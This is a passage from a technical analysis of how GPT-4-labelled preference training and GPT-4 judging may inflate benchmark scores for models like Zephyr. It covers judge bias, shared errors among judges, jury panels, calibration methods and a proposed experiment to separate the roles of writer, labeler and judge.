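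$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 24 points means Llama-2-Chat should win about 53% of direct comparisons, with ties counting half. With over 8,000 votes per model, the sampling error of the gap is only about 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratings come from votes against many opponents, not from a direct contest between the two models.

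The MT-Bench lead that Zephyr's developers emphasized therefore did not appear in people's votes. AlpacaEval, unlike MT-Bench, put Llama-2-Chat ahead. If the same kind of formula applies there, the two models' win rates against text-davinci-003 imply an expected result between them. Llama-2-Chat's odds of winning were 0.9266/0.0734 = 12.6 and Zephyr's were 0.9060/0.0940 = 9.6. The ratio is 1.31, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for Llama-2-Chat over Zephyr. On AlpacaEval 2, the corrected win rates of 14.7% for Llama-2-Chat and 13.2% for Zephyr give 53%, the same as the human votes.

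Because both models faced the same rival, any bias toward the rival cancels out of this calculation. If GPT-4 had strongly favored Zephyr because of its training data, these benchmarks should have placed Zephyr higher than people did, but they didn't. GPT-4 may still have favored it slightly, since the differences between the two models on AlpacaEval are within the margin of error. A larger bias would have to appear only on MT-Bench, where chance affects the results more because there are only 80 questions. With the repeated score of 7.02, Zephyr's lead on MT-Bench shrinks from 0.48 to 0.16.

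Other models of the period help show what MT-Bench may overrate. In the table, the MT-Bench scores for the three models trained on GPT-4's labels come from Zheng, Wang and colleagues, and those for the other three come from Zephyr's paper.

| Model | Size | GPT-4 labels | MT-Bench | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2+DPO | 70B | yes | 7.79 | 1105 |
| WizardLM | 70B | no | 7.71 | 1096 |
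| Vicuna | 33B | no | 7.12 | 1093 |
| Starling-7B | 7B | yes | 7.82 | 1083 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | no | 6.86 | 1069 |
| Zephyr | 7B | yes | 7.02 | 1045 |

MT-Bench overrates the two small models. It puts Starling-7B first, though people preferred three of the larger models, and it puts Zephyr ahead of Llama-2-Chat. If GPT-4's labels alone caused these errors, MT-Bench should overrate Tülu 2 as well, since it used Zephyr's method and the same preference data. But people ranked Tülu 2 first of the six. A small model may learn to present an answer well without gaining the knowledge behind it, and real users' varied questions would expose this more often than MT-Bench's 80 fixed ones. Six models are too few to be sure, and most of the comparisons also involve different base models and training data.

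### What tests with answer keys show

Zephyr's paper reports tests with answer keys only for the finished model. Meng and colleagues tested the SFT and DPO versions from their run of the recipe. They also trained the same SFT model on the same preference data with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.10 | 58.48 | 60.90 |
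| ARC (science questions) | 58.28 | 61.26 | 62.37 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.76 | 83.59 | 84.88 |
| Winograd (everyday reasoning) | 76.40 | 76.80 | 77.27 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 28.13 | 21.76 | 38.51 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 40.35 | 53.06 | 56.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 8.4% | 15.1% | 13.1% |

DPO raised the average of the six tests with answer keys from 57.3 to 59.2, but the whole increase came from TruthfulQA. Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data contain examples that emphasize truthfulness. UltraFeedback as first released also contained TruthfulQA's questions, so leakage is a simpler explanation. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell from 60.7 to 60.4. Two tests improved by about 3 points each, knowledge declined slightly, and math dropped by more than 6 points.

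*Style Outweighs Substance* used the same two datasets on a different base model, Llama-3-8B. DPO lowered its world knowledge score from 23.2 to 21.4 and its instruction-following score from 41.4 to 39.4, although the second drop is within the margin of error. Its safety score rose by 0.6 points. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the model's score rose from 9.2 to 13.8.

These results suggest that DPO did not broadly improve Zephyr's knowledge or reasoning. They don't show that its answers got worse, because multiple-choice tests may not measure improvements such as the worked solution Zephyr gave to the startup question after DPO.

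The KTO column shows that KTO raised the math score by 10 points using the same GPT-4 labels, so the cause of the decline in math under DPO must lie largely in how DPO uses them. KTO also improved every other test with an answer key. Yet its corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, was lower than that of the DPO version, which did slightly worse on knowledge and much worse on math. The judge's preference could be right for AlpacaEval's prompts, few of which may call for arithmetic, but it shows that the judge's score and correctness can diverge even when the training data are identical.

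### Dividing the gain

The gain in a judge's score can be split into three parts:

$$\Delta J = \Delta Q + \Delta T + \Delta F$$

Q stands for better answers, T for shared taste, and F for favor that only models in the judge's own family would show. Neither Zephyr's ablations nor the two repetitions of its recipe isolate any of these terms. Isolating them would require, at a minimum, verdicts on the SFT and DPO versions from people and from judges outside OpenAI's family. The available figures allow only rough estimates of how large each term could be.

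Family-specific favor was probably the smallest of the three. Suppose that DPO had given Zephyr the full advantage that GPT-4o shows a student trained entirely on its own text, about 5 points in an even contest. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 in log-odds. Zephyr's SFT model started at 85.65%, where the log-odds are 1.79, so the new win rate would be

$$\sigma(1.79 + 0.20) \approx 0.88$$

That is about 2.3 points more than before, or a little under half of the 4.95-point gain. The assumption is generous, because OpenAI's models wrote only some of the answers in the DPO data. Li and colleagues' leakage score after DPO was about a fifth of the score after SFT. If the advantage shrinks by the same proportion, it adds about half a point, or a tenth of the gain. Neither figure is a strict limit, because GPT-4 may be more biased than GPT-4o and the gain could be from 1.8 to 8.1 points.

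Shared taste is harder to measure. The length correction gives a partial estimate of 14% to 37%, but it comes from other runs on AlpacaEval 2, so it can't simply be added to the figures for family favor. The estimate also includes some useful detail, which belongs under better answers, but leaves out tone and layout, which seem to sway judges at least as much as length does. No available measurement separates tone and layout from better content in Zephyr's case, so shared taste could be a small part of the gain or most of it.

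Defenders of the recipe can reply that a style people like is an improvement, since a complete, well-organized and polite answer serves users better than a curt one with the same facts. Style does affect people's votes. When LMSYS (2024) adjusted Chatbot Arena's ratings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On this view, much of what looks like matching the judge would be giving users answers they prefer.

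The reply holds for people's own preferences, and it rules out treating all of T as inflation. But a person who votes after a quick read may miss the same errors as a model judge, so a popular style can hide a wrong answer from both. A judge may also favor the same things people do, but more strongly, as GPT-4 and Claude-3 may have done with UltraLM-13B-PPO's answers to UltraChat prompts. This excess raises a benchmark score without giving people anything they prefer, and a second model judge wouldn't reveal it.

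## Separating the writer, the labeler and the judge

Zephyr's gain is hard to divide because GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the grades. Avoiding this problem takes roles that are independent, which is a stricter requirement than choosing models from different companies. A labeler and a judge are independent if, among answers of equal quality, knowing that the labeler has misjudged one doesn't help predict whether the judge will too. With E for a model's error and Q for the answer's quality, this requires

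$$\operatorname{Cov}(E_{\text{labeler}},\,E_{\text{judge}} \mid Q) = 0$$

Similarly, a writer and a judge are independent if the judge's errors don't depend on whose text the student learned from. Both conditions are about how models behave, and the name of the company that made them is only a clue to that.

### Different companies, shared errors

A judge may have learned from another family's output. Open judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts came to favor GPT-4's answers, so replacing GPT-4 with one of them may leave much of the bias in place. Some models can't be assigned to one family. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a small news summarizer on text written by a Llama model that had learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1.

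Two judges can also make the same mistakes without any known link between them. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version, CAPA, also accounts for whether two wrong models chose the same wrong option and how confident the models were.

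In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions, and nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

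A judge that gets something wrong will approve any answer with the same mistake, whichever model wrote it. Because this isn't favoritism in the usual sense, keeping the judge's own family out of a comparison isn't enough to prevent it. The result concerns facts and reasoning, so it extends to preferences among chat answers only by analogy. The problem may also be growing, because Goel and colleagues found that the more capable of 130 models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

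*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* offers a test for individual pairs of models. The researchers estimate each question's difficulty from how many of the other models fail it, and use that to predict each model's chance of failing. They then count how often two models fail together beyond what those chances imply:

$$\mathrm{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\big(Y_{i,t}\,Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big)$$

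Y is 1 when a model fails question t and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted chance of failing. The weight a_t is the share of other models that answered correctly, so easy questions count more. If two models each have a 10% chance of failing an easy question, they should fail it together 1% of the time, and a rate of 5% would point to a shared blind spot. A second measure counts how often two wrong models pick the same wrong option.

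Among 18 models from six families, the researchers found significant links between models from different companies, including some among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then had three judges mark answers to new questions. The more a judge's failures overlapped with a model's, the larger the share of that model's approved answers that were wrong. The rank correlation was about 0.51 for both measures.

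The share of approved answers that are wrong is an imperfect sign of bias, because it is higher for weak models even when a judge treats all models alike. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 8% of its approved answers are wrong, but if it is right half the time, 25% of them are wrong. Weak models also make more mistakes that a judge can share, so differences in ability may explain some of the correlation.

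### One outside judge or a panel

Using a judge from an unrelated model family removes the judge's overlap with both the writer and the labeler. It can't undo the effects of overlap between the writer and the labeler, because the student has already learned from the labeler's choices.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using several judges from different model families. On six datasets, a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge, was less biased toward its members' model families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

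Averaging the scores of a panel of judges reduces one family's bias but does not remove it. If one of three judges scores a student 6 points too high and the other two are neutral, the average is 2 points too high. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all three judges share.

Shared errors also make a panel smaller than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ̄, the number of independent votes is

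$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The result was similar, at 2.0 votes, when the models chose the better of two answers, a task closer to those in chat benchmarks.

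Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. These results are compatible with Verga and colleagues' finding, since a panel can beat one particular large judge without beating its own best member. The best member was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge to trust. A panel is a reasonable precaution in that case.

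Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence can make a weak result look firm. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. The difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant in 79% of repeated samples of 100 pairs when every vote counted separately, but in 52% when each pair counted once. The errors of two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using a different model thus lowered the correlation by only about a third.

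Choosing judges whose errors differ helps somewhat. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two judges in each with less accurate ones whose errors were less similar. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Giving the judges unequal weights is less promising. In the framework study, weighting by accuracy raised a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.1%, and also penalizing shared errors brought it to 88.2%.

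### People, answer keys and statistical corrections

Using human preference labels separates the labeler from the writer and the judge, but if GPT-4 wrote the text a student model learned from and also grades that student, GPT-4 is still both writer and judge. Having humans vote on the finished model separates the judge from the other two roles. The people who vote should not be the people who labeled, because that would recreate the overlap between labeler and judge that OpenAI checked for with InstructGPT.

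Tests with answer keys don't use a judge, so no overlap between roles can affect the grade. They work for math, code that a program can run, and instructions such as a minimum length, but they don't measure how good a conversation is.

Statistical correction keeps the related judge and tries to subtract its bias. Li and colleagues, who measured preference leakage, tested several methods on pairs of answers that people had already compared, with GPT-4 as the judge. They scored each method by its error bias:

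$$\text{Error bias} = \frac{N(\text{judge picks target, people pick other})}{N(\text{people pick other})} - \frac{N(\text{judge picks other, people pick target})}{N(\text{people pick target})}$$

The target is the answer that the judge might favor. A careless judge wrongly picks the target as often as it wrongly rejects it and scores zero, while a judge that favors the target scores above zero.

| Method | Error bias |
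|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Telling GPT-4 to be impartial didn't help, which makes sense if GPT-4 can't identify its students' answers. The paper describes the test pairs inconsistently. In the main text, the answer GPT-4 might favor comes from one of its students, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The appendix instead compares GPT-4's own answer with a student's, which would mix self-preference with leakage. Alpaca was also trained on output from text-davinci-003, not GPT-4. The table is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how large the leakage is.

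Calibration estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and subtracts it from later verdicts. In a hypothetical example, people prefer a student model and its rival equally often, but the judge gives the student a 60% chance of being better. The judge's bias toward the student is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in log-odds. If the judge later gives the student a 55% chance, or 0.20 in log-odds, subtracting the bias leaves −0.21, or 45%, so the corrected verdict favors the rival.

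The method requires knowing which answers come from a related student, and many developers don't disclose their training data. It also requires the judge's probabilities, or enough repeated verdicts to estimate them. The separate examples should include human verdicts, because otherwise the correction would also remove any lead the student deserves. The examples must also resemble the test. The single correction for all cases made the bias worse, while the contextual version, which estimated the bias from similar examples, more than halved it.

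Calibration can't replace people altogether. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

### The smallest informative experiment

Two model families, A and B, would be enough to separate the overlaps. Each family writes answers to the same prompts, and a developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model on each set. Each family then labels the same preference pairs, and the developer trains each fine-tuned copy separately on each set of labels. This takes two SFT runs and four DPO runs, and produces four students. A judge from each family compares the students' answers with those of a model from neither family, and people vote on a sample of the same answers.

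The win rates in this table are invented to show how to read such an experiment.

| Writer | Labeler | Judge A | Judge B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| A | B | 60% | 56% | 51% |
| B | A | 52% | 56% | 47% |
| B | B | 48% | 56% | 45% |

Averaging over the labelers lets us measure the bias toward a writer. Judge A puts writer A's students 10 points ahead of writer B's, and Judge B puts them 2 points behind. The judges differ by 12 points, so on average each favors its own family's students by 6. People put A's students 4 points ahead, so both judges are off by 6 points.

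The same calculation for labelers, averaging over the writers, gives a bias of 2 points per judge. Shared taste shows up in the scores judges give students when neither the writer nor the labeler came from the judge's family. Judge B gives the first student 52% and people give it 49%, while Judge A gives the last one 48% and people give it 45%. The 3 extra points can't come from the judge sharing a family with the writer or the labeler. The human column also shows that students do worse when one family both writes and labels. People give those two students 47% on average and the two mixed ones 49%.

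Real data would be noisier. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the margin of error for the writer bias would be about ±2.5 points if all verdicts were independent, small enough to detect a bias of 6 points but not one of 2. With 400 human votes per student, the margin for shared taste would be about ±4 points, too wide to detect the 3 points in the example. At AlpacaFarm's rates, all 1,600 votes would cost about $480, so a larger human sample would be affordable.

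### Roles in newer recipes

Some newer preference data no longer depend on GPT-4. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Tülu 3 still followed the UltraFeedback pattern. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, also used a method that needs no labeler. It pairs answers from a large and a small model of one family and assumes the large model's answer is better. This removes the labeler's bias, but every preferred answer comes from a single writer.

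ActiveUltraFeedback's pipeline draws answers from 30 open models in 12 families and scores them with Qwen3-235B. The student is a Llama-based version of Tülu 3. With AlpacaEval 2's default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, the labeler and judge would come from different companies. The pool of writers includes Qwen models, however, so the Qwen family still writes some of the answers it labels. The paper's impact statement warns in general terms that such pipelines may amplify judges' biases.

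Its results also show why tests with answer keys should accompany a judge's score. Training on pairs of answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, with the larger model's answer always preferred, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 31.6 points. Of the paper's own methods, the one with the highest average gain across all four tests raised it by 25.9. On the other three tests, which have answer keys, the average gains were 7.7 and 8.3 points respectively, a difference within the noise. Training on the Qwen pairs may have improved conversation, or it may have taught a style that the judge scores highly.

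Chaganti separated the roles further. For the news summarizer, a Qwen model, a panel of models from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral graded summaries of 93 articles, which excluded the model families of both the writer and the student. The judges compared each summary with the article instead of the writer's summary, so imitating the writer was not a criterion. As a check, they also graded 30 summaries paired with the wrong article and marked none as faithful. The panel may still not be fully independent, since NVIDIA has built some of its models on Llama, which DeepSeek also used to build the writer. The study also has no human labels, so it can't detect a preference that all three judges share.
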